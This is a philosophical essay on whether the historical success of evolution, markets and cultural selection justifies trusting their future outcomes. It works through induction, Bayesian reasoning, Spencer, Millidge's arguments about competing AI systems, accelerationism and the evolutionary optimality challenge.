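# Whether the Past Success of an Optimising Process Justifies Trusting Its Future Outcomes

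## The argument from past success and what it assumes

Natural selection, cultural change and market competition all generate variety and keep only some of it. Over long periods they have produced minds, language, cooperation among strangers and, in the last few centuries, a steep rise in living standards. Some people infer from this record that the same processes will go on producing good things, and some go further and prefer them to anybody's deliberate plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, called the inference the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best, and argued that agnosticism fits the evidence better. The question belongs partly to biology and economics, but much of it is about how strongly a run of good results supports expecting more.

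### Optimising processes

An optimising process generates variants and keeps those that score better on some criterion, whether or not anyone intends it to. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, gives the example of a car. Rearranging its parts at random would almost never produce a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as good as the original. An optimising process can reliably produce arrangements as improbable as the car. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong measures this power in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one over the probability of getting a result at least as good without optimisation. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. The measure covers only how improbable the result was, so a vaccine and a nerve agent might both score 20.

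An optimising process favours variants that meet its selection criterion, which differs from case to case. In natural selection, mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes produce the variants, and types that leave more surviving copies become more common. The criterion is therefore fitness, meaning how well a type leaves copies of itself in a given environment. A type can be fit without its success being good at all. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proven fitter, but nobody would have to call that a good outcome.

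Cultural and technological variants come from invention, imperfect copying and the combination of older practices. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defines technology as all the instrumentally useful information that people can pass on through culture. His examples include language, double-entry bookkeeping, tractors and machine guns. Several criteria affect which variants spread. A habit may spread because onlookers copy it, a production method because firms that use it earn more, and a weapon because armies without it lose. Some practices spread mainly through births. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, have grown because their women bear nine children on average, a figure Bostrom cites from older demographic work.

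An engineer generates variants as sketches, calculations and prototypes, and discards most of them before building the final design. The engineer chooses among them using a specification that somebody set, such as the load a bridge must carry at a certain cost. Other people can read the specification and object to it, which nobody can do with evolutionary fitness, though it may still be wrong.

There are no sharp boundaries between the three cases. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether natural selection will shape advanced AI, treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions, and as less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. Dog breeding falls somewhere in the middle. One case can also operate inside another. Engineers at a car company work to a specification, while competition between car companies selects among the specifications by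 profit, so the whole industry can move in a direction that none of its engineers chose.

### The premises

The record Bostrom describes runs from unconscious life through consciousness, language and reason to the past few hundred years, in which life expectancy, productivity and scientific knowledge have risen enormously. On the Panglossian view, this record is good reason to think that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, "will continue to lead in desirable directions". Bostrom objects that much of the past success may have been luck, and that even if it was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that the trend will last. Most of his paper develops the second objection.

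Bostrom states the inference in a sentence. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The process has produced outcomes that people endorse on reflection.
2. The record is a fair sample of what the process tends to produce.
3. The standard by which people judge the outcomes is independent of the process.
4. Whatever made the process yield good outcomes before will still operate in the period that the forecast covers (the stability condition).

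Therefore the future outcomes of the process will probably be good.

Philippe Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, is one of the few participants in the debate who deny that the record is good. He argues that believers in progress count the problems that technology solves and leave out the ones it creates. For example, engineers might one day build microscopic robots to stop other microscopic robots from multiplying out of control. People would hail the achievement, but it would only restore roughly the safety that everyone had before the dangerous robots existed. Verdoux adds that hunter-gatherers, with very little technology, lived healthy lives with more leisure than most people have today.

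He also tries to show that matters are getting worse, but his evidence for this is thinner. He compares Bostrom's list of 23 categories of existential risk (risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin) with the one or two categories that existed before 1945, and reports a 12- to 23-fold increase. But the number of categories depends on how finely one divides them, and four of the 23 are catch-alls for "something unforeseen". He also combines several probabilities into a rising trend, but they are guesses about different things, from President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in 1962 to the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent chance of extinction within 500 years. The bookkeeping point still holds, because an honest record must be a net one, and netting lowers the score by an amount that nobody has worked out.

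In the 2009 paper, Bostrom also prefers the term "technological development" to "progress", because greater capability does not by definition make things better. Growing capability and improvement may have gone together in the past, with many exceptions, but they could stop doing so.

The dispute over luck is about whether the record is a fair sample. One problem is observation selection effects, which arise because only some histories contain anyone able to look back on them. Some people attack the independence premise on the grounds that evolution and culture also shaped the tastes and morals by which people now judge those processes. If competition among religions had filled the world with congregations that were pleased with their own religion, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that the religion was any good.

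Most of the debate concerns the stability condition. Some economists and evolutionary thinkers defend it by arguing that competition rewards much of what people value. Bostrom challenges it with scenarios in which complexity keeps growing while consciousness or leisure disappears. Others ask whether specific conditions behind the good record, such as slow human reproduction, still hold.

### What "trust" can mean

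The argument concludes that the future will probably be good. People who say they trust evolution or the market often mean more than this. They may mean that leaving the process alone will turn out better than steering it, or that nobody needs to watch for trouble and be able to step in. None of these three claims implies the others.

Predicting how a process will turn out does not settle whether intervening would improve the outcome. If a river floods gently and fertilises the fields in most years, its record supports a good forecast, but the farmers might still do better with a sluice. A patient with a grave illness may be wise to refuse a risky operation, although the outlook is poor either way. Bostrom's paper distinguishes these questions. He argues that if evolution is heading somewhere terrible, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level,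 could redirect it. But he warns that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, and he treats the choice of present policies as a separate question. A reader could therefore accept his whole case against the optimistic forecast and still oppose steering evolution.

Evidence for the comparison is likewise poor evidence for the forecast. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg later posed the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would improve human beings, why have they not already evolved that way? The question is a reason to be careful about meddling with a working body, but it gives no information about how the species will have evolved in ten thousand years without intervention.

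The value of watching a process depends on the rare cases in which it goes badly. Imagine a process that goes well 95 times in 100 and does 100 units of damage when it goes badly. An inspection that prevents half of the bad cases saves 2.5 units on average. If the inspection is as burdensome as one unit of damage, it is worthwhile even though the process will very probably go well. Watching also doesn't require constant steering. Bostrom's singleton could permit novelty and experiment because it would keep the capacity to intervene later if a development turned malignant.

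### Induction and the chicken

The forecast is an inductive inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what could justify any such inference. Pure logic cannot, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature may change and trees flourish in January. Experience cannot either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption would be circular. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the assumption the Uniformity Principle and describes many attempts to defend it, none of which has won general agreement. Hume attributed inductive inferences to custom, or habit, and did not advise anyone to stop making them.

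Hume's problem of induction applies as much to the belief that bread will nourish us tomorrow as it does to the Panglossian view. Someone who rejects the argument from past success on Hume's grounds alone should therefore be equally doubtful about bread. It is more useful to ask why some inductions are so much better than others.

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inductive inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Chemists rely on the bismuth inference after measuring a few samples, but the wax inference is fragile. Norton argues that this is because samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The strength of the induction therefore comes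 from a fact about the subject matter rather than from its logical form. Norton's wider theory, that all inductive justification comes from such facts, has critics. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disagreements about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. Any theory of induction must still explain the contrast between bismuth and wax.

The Panglossian argument relies on the stability condition in the same way that an inference about bismuth relies on the uniformity of elements. We can infer the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples because samples of an element are alike in the relevant way, but different waxes can melt at different temperatures. There is some reason to suspect that "evolution" is more like wax, because the word covers the copying of genes, the imitation of customs and the survival of firms. A good record in one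 of these supports trust in the others only if the same mechanism produced the good results in each.

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, gave the best-known example of an induction that fails. A farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. Russell concluded that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same, but that whether they have good grounds for the expectation is a separate question. The story also shows that a run of good results may not reveal the criterion an optimising process is following. The farmer always wanted a bird heavy enough to eat, and until the last day, feeding the chicken served both that aim and the chicken's welfare.

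A longer run of past successes does not necessarily make a prediction more reliable. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predicting the next case in a series, which Henderson illustrates with draws from an urn of white and black balls. If *n* of *N* draws have been white, and every proportion of white balls was equally probable at the start, the probability that the next is white is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2). A chicken that applied the rule after 100 feedings in 100 days would put the chance of another at 101/102, or about 99 per cent, and would be most confident on the night before its death. The rule assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. Henderson describes this as a natural way to formalise the idea that the past resembles the future. The assumption is reasonable for balls in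 an urn but false for a bird that gets heavier every day.

One might defend the forecast by noting that optimists in 1800 and 1900 turned out to be right. Their successes are what Russell, in the chapter *On Induction*, calls past futures, which people have by now experienced, as distinct from future futures, which they have not. The chicken's expectation of food had also been right every day until the man who fed it wrung its neck.

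### Updating by likelihood ratios

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a record is worth. The idea is to compare two hypotheses and ask how probable the evidence would be if each were true. The probability of the evidence under one hypothesis, divided by its probability under the other, is the likelihood ratio. The rule for changing one's mind, which DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby explain in an introduction to Bayes' rule, is then

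posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

Suppose the farmer is either keeping the chicken as a pet or fattening it for the table, and the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of pet. Either way, the farmer feeds the chicken every day while it is young, so a feeding has probability 1 on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many times the chicken is fed. Then the farmer weighs the chicken. If a pet owner would do this with probability 0.2 and a farmer fattening it with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the odds fall to 3 to 4. The probability that the chicken is a pet drops from 0.75 to about 0.43.

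Feedings can become good evidence once the bird has reached table weight. Suppose a fattener would then kill it on any given day with probability one half. Ten more daily feedings have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the farmer is a fattener and 1 if he is a pet owner, so they shift the odds heavily back towards his being a pet owner. The length of a record therefore matters less than whether it includes occasions on which the rival hypothesis made failure probable.

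The rival hypothesis to the Panglossian view is that evolution and markets produce whatever reproduces, sells or wins wars, and that this has so far mostly coincided with what people endorse. A good record counts against this hypothesis to the extent that it includes cases where the selection criterion conflicted with human values and the outcome was still good. The abolition of slavery looks like such a case, since slavery was still profitable in many places when it ended. But campaigners and legislators ended it on purpose, so an advocate of steering can also cite it as evidence.

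## The case that competition will keep producing what we value

Charles Darwin ended *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with a forecast. He reasoned that because all living things descend from forms that lived in a remote geological age, the chain of generations had never broken and no cataclysm had devastated the whole world. Therefore, "we may look with some confidence to a secure future". He also expected bodies and minds to tend to become more perfect, because natural selection works "solely by and for the good of each being". He later softened the forecast slightly, according to Darwin Online's comparison of six editions. Up to 1869 the secure future is of "equally inappreciable length", but in 1872 its length is only "great".

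Darwin's forecast covers life as a whole, so humans can take no particular comfort from it. A few lines earlier he warns that very few living species will have any descendants in the distant future, since most past species left none. His promise of improvement also depends on what "good" means. Under his own theory it means only fitness, so a tapeworm whose ancestors lost their digestive tract counts as improved.

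In *Social Statics*, Herbert Spencer (1851) treated improvement as a law. He argued that all evil comes from a poor fit between a creature and its conditions. Because faculties grow with use and shrink with neglect, he reasoned, the fit must improve and evil must eventually disappear. Spencer held that the laws of society are as inflexible as those of physics, and he offered history as proof that injustice never benefits those who commit it. The East India Company conquered province after province and ended up some £50 million in debt. The British silk trade stagnated under protective duties, then more than doubled within fourteen years of their reduction. Slave countries, he wrote, were comparatively poor all over the world.

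Slavery is a bad example for Spencer, since Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that plantations in the American South still profited from it up to the Civil War. According to *From Optimism to Pessimism*, an essay on his political thought, Spencer himself came to regard slavery and serfdom as necessary stages on the way to free societies. He thought they were wrong in absolute terms but better than the slaughter of captives that came before. A theory that can treat slavery both as a violation that societies suffer for and as a stage they must pass through is compatible with almost any historical record.

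Spencer's 1857 essay *Progress* redefined the word as a change from the uniform to the varied, and explained this change by the tendency of every cause to have several effects. He deliberately left human happiness out of the definition, but still called progress beneficent. By 1892 he was less sure, and the contents page of *Social Statics, abridged and revised* lists his old chapter on the disappearance of evil as "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil".

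Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, and that human minds are now joining into a layer of thought around the planet. He expected this layer to converge on a supreme centre of consciousness, the Omega Point. Part of his argument is that the universe would be absurd if thought arose only to be stifled. Someone who doesn't already believe that the universe makes sense has no reason to accept that part. Even Teilhard allowed that evil might grow alongside good until the end.

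In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright proposed a mechanism that people can check. The title comes from game theory, where a game is non-zero-sum if the players can gain together or lose together. For example, Shoshone families in the North American desert mostly foraged alone, but when jackrabbits were plentiful, a dozen or more families would join up and drive them into nets hundreds of feet long, directed by a "rabbit boss". No family could have caught as many by itself. Wright argues that people keep discovering games like this, that writing, money and roads let more people play them, and that groups which play well outgrow or conquer the rest. Societies therefore grow more complex, from bands to chiefdoms to states to a world economy. He makes a similar argument about genes, cells and bodies, disagreeing with Stephen Jay Gould, who saw the same trend as a by-product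 of random change.

War supports Wright's argument, because a common enemy gives people a reason to cooperate. But it also shows that more cooperation does not necessarily mean better outcomes. Cooperation within a well-organised army is positive-sum for its members but disastrous for the town in its path. Wright also counts games that everybody loses, such as a nuclear war, as non-zero-sum.

### Millidge's argument

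The most detailed recent version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he asks what would happen to human values if very many AI systems competed. He calls this scenario AI polytheism, and one in which a single system dominates AI monotheism. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that polytheism is more likely because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale and the leading competitors are closely matched.

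The writer Scott Alexander argued in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that harsh enough competition eliminates everything that does not help a competitor win. Millidge replies that humans themselves came out of Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources can barely support them. If such competition destroyed all values, Millidge argues, creatures like us who worry about losing them should not exist.

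Millidge begins his positive case by claiming that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. A group that works together will beat the same number of people fighting one another. But each member can gain by cheating, so a group lasts only if it can deal with cheats. He thinks that most of what we call human values came from solving this problem. Affection and friendship bind people who help each other in trouble. Anger makes them punish those who break the social contract. Even envy is useful, since it stops any one member from becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Play and curiosity arose separately, as ways for a learning animal to explore.

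Culture builds on these drives. Each generation is born ignorant of the rules that keep cooperation going, so its elders have to put the rules into a form children can learn. Over time people distil them into ideas such as honour, justice and charity, and eventually into philosophical theories. Millidge explains liberalism in the same way, as a social technology that lets people work together despite disagreeing about religion or the good life. He says that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries, and he thinks a society of AI systems might reinvent something similar.

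Alexander and others credit many good things to slack, meaning spare resources that let a creature do something other than survive. Millidge disagrees. He argues that organisms drift when competitive pressure eases and that, because most departures from a working design are bad, the result is usually strange and not even something we value.

The evidence for this is uneven. Millidge points to pets and other mammals as proof that friendship and curiosity are not peculiar to humans, but mammals inherited much of their emotional makeup from common ancestors, so dogs and people are not independent examples. Ants are a better test because their cooperation evolved separately, and an ant colony has little that anyone would call friendship. The rise of liberal societies is also hard to interpret, because several of them had overseas empires and much of their competitive success came at the expense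 of people to whom they did not extend liberal rights.

*Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes, much as Millidge does, that a morality which evolved by natural selection might be universal. *The Selfish Machine* treats natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and notes that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Millidge agrees that they depend on such conditions, which makes his version of the argument easier to assess than Spencer's.

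### How competition can preserve variety

Millidge uses plankton to counter the fear that competition lets a single best type win and makes everything the same. Plankton live in a fairly uniform ocean and compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet they remain enormously diverse. He gives several reasons why no super-organism takes over. A creature has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others that eat it, infest it or live off its waste. The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's success depends on how common it is.

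Suppose that there are two types of plankton, A and B, and that a virus attacks only A. The virus spreads more easily when A is common. Let *p* be the share of A in the population. On average each B leaves 1 descendant in the next generation, and each A leaves

1.2 − 0.4*p*.

When A makes up 10 per cent of the population, each A leaves 1.16 descendants, and A's share rises to about 11.4 per cent in the next generation. When A makes up 90 per cent, each leaves 0.84, and A's share falls to about 88.3 per cent. The two types do equally well when *p* is one half, and the population moves towards that mixture from either side. Neither type can eliminate the other, even though A has a 20 per cent advantage when it is rare.

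The result depends on the numbers. If the virus were milder and each A left 1.2 − 0.1*p* descendants, A would leave at least 1.1 however common it became, and B would die out. Variety survives only if the penalty for being common is larger than the winner's initial advantage. Millidge compares the process to coalition politics, in which everyone gangs up on whoever is taking over, but a coalition can also be too weak to stop them.

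Frequency dependence can preserve bad things as well. In the hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, animals meet in pairs over a resource worth 2 points. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each loses 1 point on average once injuries are counted. Hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Everyone then averages half a point, whereas a population of doves would average a full point. Frequency dependence keeps hawks from taking over, but it also keeps them from dying out. The game supports Millidge's claim that competition need not produce uniformity, but it does not show that the surviving variety is worth having.

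### The conditions

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. He lists six, and his discussion of AI implies a seventh, that the agents remain separate. The table shows how AI systems might fail to meet each one.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system becomes far stronger than the rest |
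| Gains from cooperation | Agents with wholly opposed aims have nothing to trade | Each system pursues a single goal over a very long time |
| A need to prevent cheating and deception | Many human values exist to deal with cheats | Systems read one another's internal states, so cheating stops |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats meet their victims again | No failure suggested |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | They may communicate better than people do |
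| Limited computation | Simple rules save working out every case | Systems calculate each time whether cheating pays |
| Separate agents | Bargaining needs at least two parties | Systems merge or copy themselves |

The first condition is less strict than it sounds. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other individual from being more powerful than all the others combined. If one system has 30 units of strength and ten others have 10 each, any four of the ten can stop it. If it has 200, all ten together cannot stop it, and it does not need their goodwill.

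Reputation is valuable because agents may meet again. Suppose that two agents each get 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. In a single meeting, cheating always scores higher. But suppose each meeting has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Always cooperating then earns an average of 30 points over the whole relationship, while always cheating earns 5 points at the first meeting and 1 at each later one, for an average total of 14. If the chance of meeting again were only 40 per cent, cooperation would average 5 points and cheating about 5.7. Millidge is right that repetition can make cooperation the better choice, but he overstates the result when he calls a forgiving form of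 tit-for-tat the optimal strategy, because no strategy is best against every possible opponent.

His remarks about monitoring and computation are more surprising, because in both cases AI systems might cooperate better than humans and have less that we would recognise as values. On his account, a rule such as "do not steal" is a simple summary of a calculation that theft usually brings retaliation, and people follow the rule because they cannot do the calculation every time. A system that could do the calculation every time would not need the rule. It might still behave peacefully for ever, if cheating never benefited it.

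Merging raises a problem for AI polytheism. Millidge asks why the first empires did not conquer the world, since each conquest brought more resources for the next. He attributes this to the difficulty of coordination. A pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and tax collectors who might keep the taxes, whereas an AI system could send a copy of itself. Without that difficulty, minds might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals, and Millidge accepts that the process might always end in a singleton.

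He hopes that a mind that grows by attracting members would need values with broad appeal, since nobody who dislikes paper clips would join a mind devoted to making them. One reader pointed out that a staple-lover with 1 per cent of the bargaining power might gladly merge into a mind that cares 99 per cent about paper clips and 1 per cent about staples. Both sides would gain by their own standards without becoming any nicer.

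The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can, under some conditions, settle into equilibria that preserve their citizens' welfare. This supports the optimists, but the article's example of such a condition is that only two states are competing.

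### Replies to Millidge

In a LessWrong comment on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, one reader denied that competition had to produce the drives Millidge describes. The reader argued that evolution could have found other ways to get a social, tool-using omnivore to reproduce, with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Both kinds of leg are good for walking, and very different instincts might likewise support cooperation. This weakens the inference from "AI systems will cooperate" to "AI systems will have values like ours".

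Other readers asked who would belong to the cooperating group. One wrote that humans have been kind mainly to beings of roughly equal power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another pointed to corporations, which have reputations, make agreements and form alliances. These are useful abilities, but nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world of only corporations would be dead. Trust and coalitions among machines might likewise exclude humans, or involve no conscious being who could enjoy them.

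The longest objection, from one commenter, distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from treating people well because it is useful. Useful behaviour can become a habit that an agent follows without thinking about why, but such habits are fragile. As a child, the commenter had learned to ask their parents for lifts, and dropped the habit soon after it stopped working. People who cooperate out of habit will likewise stop when cooperation is no longer useful, perhaps a little later than those who weigh the benefits every time. Real friendship is an intrinsic concern that evolution built into people, and it survives changes in what is useful.

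This objection applies especially to Millidge's account of computation. He suggests that only an extremely powerful mind could do without broad moral rules. The commenter replied that ordinary people revise thousands of practical rules whenever circumstances change, so superintelligence isn't necessary.

Millidge could answer that intrinsic concern for others evolved too, because it helped. Models of cooperation do not have to assume pure self-interest. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) models reciprocity between agents that infer what is going on in others' minds and value others' payoffs as well as their own. Whether competition between AI systems would favour such agents over ones that cooperate only out of calculated self-interest is a separate question. AI systems can copy themselves and inspect one another, so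 the human case could be a poor guide.

The same critic added that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did in human evolution. He still thought cooperation might be a common outcome, but said it "doesn't have to involve humans" or match the values we think of as good.

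This concession leaves only the claim that competition can produce good values, and the single example of humans is enough to support it. Predicting that competition probably will do so again requires the conditions to hold, and Millidge himself gives reasons why they may not. His practical suggestions fit this weaker position. He wants people to give as many AI systems as possible at least some human values, so that those systems can band together against the rest, and to connect human brains more directly to machines so that people can take part. Both require deliberate effort before competition shapes the outcome.

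### Human numbers as evidence

Jacob Cannell (2023) makes a different case for optimism in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that our species is a spectacular success by evolution's own measure, the number of copies of human genes. He puts its score at more than ten thousand times that of a typical great ape species. He is responding to writers on AI risk, who often say that evolution failed to get what it selected for, because it built brains by selecting for reproduction and people then used those brains to invent contraception. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other clever animals, and we don't.

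The best reply is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows more numerous. A commenter called TekhneMakre illustrated this with a gene that helps its carriers but harms the species. Suppose that carriers always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone's number of offspring falls by up to 20 per cent as the gene spreads. Carriers keep their 5 per cent advantage throughout, so selection favours the gene until every member of the species has it. Each then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring for every one it would have left before the gene appeared. A population that had only been replacing itself would shrink by 16 per cent a generation.

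Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and species, so a gene that drives its species extinct disappears too. His critics agreed that this happens but said it is a small part of selection compared with competition between genes within a species. The critics' argument is stronger. Success is also too easy to claim if we call a large population the goal because humans turned out to have one.

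Even if Cannell is right about evolution's criterion, his argument shows only that humans have done well by it. One participant in the discussion preferred to measure success by total body mass, and noted that cattle then outrank humans because we breed them for food. Success by that measure may still be bad for the individual animals, which we slaughter.

### Accelerationism

Accelerationists want technological and economic competition to go faster, some because they expect people to benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that markets and technology form an upward spiral in which new inventions lower prices, lower prices free up money for new wants, and spending on those wants funds more inventions. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they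 create, while the rest goes to society. The estimate is good evidence that innovators don't keep most of the gains. But it describes how innovators and society shared the benefits of past innovations, without subtracting harms such as pollution, and it is limited evidence about a technology that could replace its customers as workers.

Andreessen calls the spiral the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the British philosopher Nick Land, and insists that it works for us. Land thinks it does not, and he does not object to that. He wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes capitalism as growing for its own sake, with humankind as its temporary host.

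Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has elements of both positions. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), was published under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord. It starts from the idea that matter tends to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing and using up energy, and it treats life, intelligence and markets as products of that tendency. It recommends following this "will of the universe" towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, and professes no special loyalty to biological life. Even if the physics is correct, it cannot support the recommendation, because using up energy faster does not make an outcome worth pursuing. A forest fire, for example, uses up energy faster than the forest did.

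In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, puts more weight on inevitability. Inventors have often made the same discovery independently, and civilisations with no contact have developed similar tools. Mechanize infers that full automation will arrive whatever any one company decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. Independent discovery suggests that a single inventor's refusal rarely stops a useful technology. But it is little evidence of whether the results will be good, and even a short delay could matter if people used it to prepare.

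## The case for trusting evolved arrangements over deliberate design

Someone can trust evolution without sharing the hopes of Darwin, Spencer or the accelerationists. On a more modest view, an existing body or custom has survived trials that its would-be improvers do not understand, so anyone who wants to redesign it has to show that the new version is better. This view concerns when to intervene and does not predict what evolution will produce.

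The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known version of this argument in 1929. He imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A more intelligent reformer refuses to let him destroy it until he has found out what it is for. Someone built the fence, presumably for a reason, but nobody built the human liver or decided that English should have irregular verbs, so in these cases the argument needs a substitute for the builder's reason. Selection can sometimes provide one, because a trait that did its bearers more harm than good would probably have become rare. How probable this is depends on how good a search method evolution is.

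### Two ways of searching

Natural selection works by small steps and without foresight. Each variant has to survive as it is, so a change's possible usefulness later can't offset the harm it does now. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, is one result. On the left side of the body, it branches off a larger nerve in the chest, passes under the main artery from the heart, and climbs back up the neck to the voice box. In a giraffe, the detour is several metres long. The fish from which mammals descend had no necks, and the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route to the gills. As necks grew longer, each small lengthening of the nerve did little harm, whereas a shorter route would have required rearranging the embryo's blood vessels at the same time.

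An evolved arrangement can be stuck at what biologists call a local optimum, where every small change makes matters worse even though some larger set of changes would make them better. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, mention a case in human blood. People with two copies of a gene variant called HbC resist malaria without getting sickle-cell anaemia, so a population in which everybody had two copies would do well. But one copy of HbC paired with either of the more common variants is a disadvantage, and HbC stays rare because nearly everyone who carries a rare variant has only one copy.

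Evolution is also slow. Suppose that a mutation gives its carriers 0.1 per cent more offspring and starts in 0.01 per cent of the population. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation, and it has to grow about 10,000-fold before carriers make up half the population. This takes

ln 9,999 / ln 1.001 ≈ 9,200 generations,

or some 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure for a recessive mutation, but a recessive mutation would take far longer, because it has no effect in people with a single copy.

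An engineer can avoid these traps by starting from the goal, working backwards to the necessary changes and making them all at once. Engineers can also use materials that no organism produces, such as titanium, and can scrap a bad design while it is still a drawing. Natural selection removes a bad design only when the creatures that have it die or fail to reproduce. In the book chapter *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan count the suffering this causes as a moral reason to prefer deliberate genetic change.

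Engineers work from an incomplete model of what they are changing. Geneticists gave a strain of laboratory mice, nicknamed Doogie, better memories, and the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A laboratory trial measures the effects that researchers thought to look for, usually over months or a few years. Natural selection acts on whole animals through famine, infection and childbirth for thousands of generations, so a harmful side effect can make a trait rarer even if nobody has noticed it.

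Natural selection removes harmful traits only to the extent that they reduce reproduction. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes diarrhoea less common in childhood. Where diarrhoea killed many children and few people grew old, the variant's benefit to fitness outweighed its harm. A trait's long survival under natural selection is therefore better evidence that it is safe for the young than for the old.

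Deliberate design also differs less from evolution than it seems to. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) suggests that people may have arrived at violins, medical cures and styles of high jumping by a hit-or-miss process much like natural selection. A violin maker who copies an old instrument relies on its track record, just as a villager does in keeping an old custom. A design that comes from theory alone has no such record, so it needs the most further evidence before people can trust it.

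### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this reasoning into a test for proposed human enhancements. The test is to ask why we have not already evolved that way. They define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of the body beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new capacity such as a magnetic sense. They compare evolution to a great engineer to find where the comparison fails, since a lesser engineer might do better there.

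They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved (which the 2021 paper calls "altered tradeoffs"), natural selection may have been unable to produce the better version ("evolutionary incapacity"), or the better version may be better by our standards but not for fitness ("value discordance").

The likelihood ratios from the story of the chicken show why these answers matter. Suppose laboratory results give a new drug an even chance of being a real improvement. If it is one, and natural selection could have produced the same effect and would have favoured it, there may be only a 1 in 10 chance that humans would still lack the effect. If the drug is not an improvement, they would almost certainly lack it. Since we do lack it, the odds that the drug is an improvement fall from even to 1:10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If natural selection could never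 have produced the effect, humans would lack it either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one half. A good answer to the challenge therefore removes one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, without adding evidence that it will work.

The brain's use of energy is the main example of an altered tradeoff. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns. For most of human history food was often scarce, so a brain that needed more energy was a serious risk, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Many people now have plenty to eat and access to caesarean sections. If a treatment gave them more mental energy and its only drawback was burning more calories, it would pass the test.

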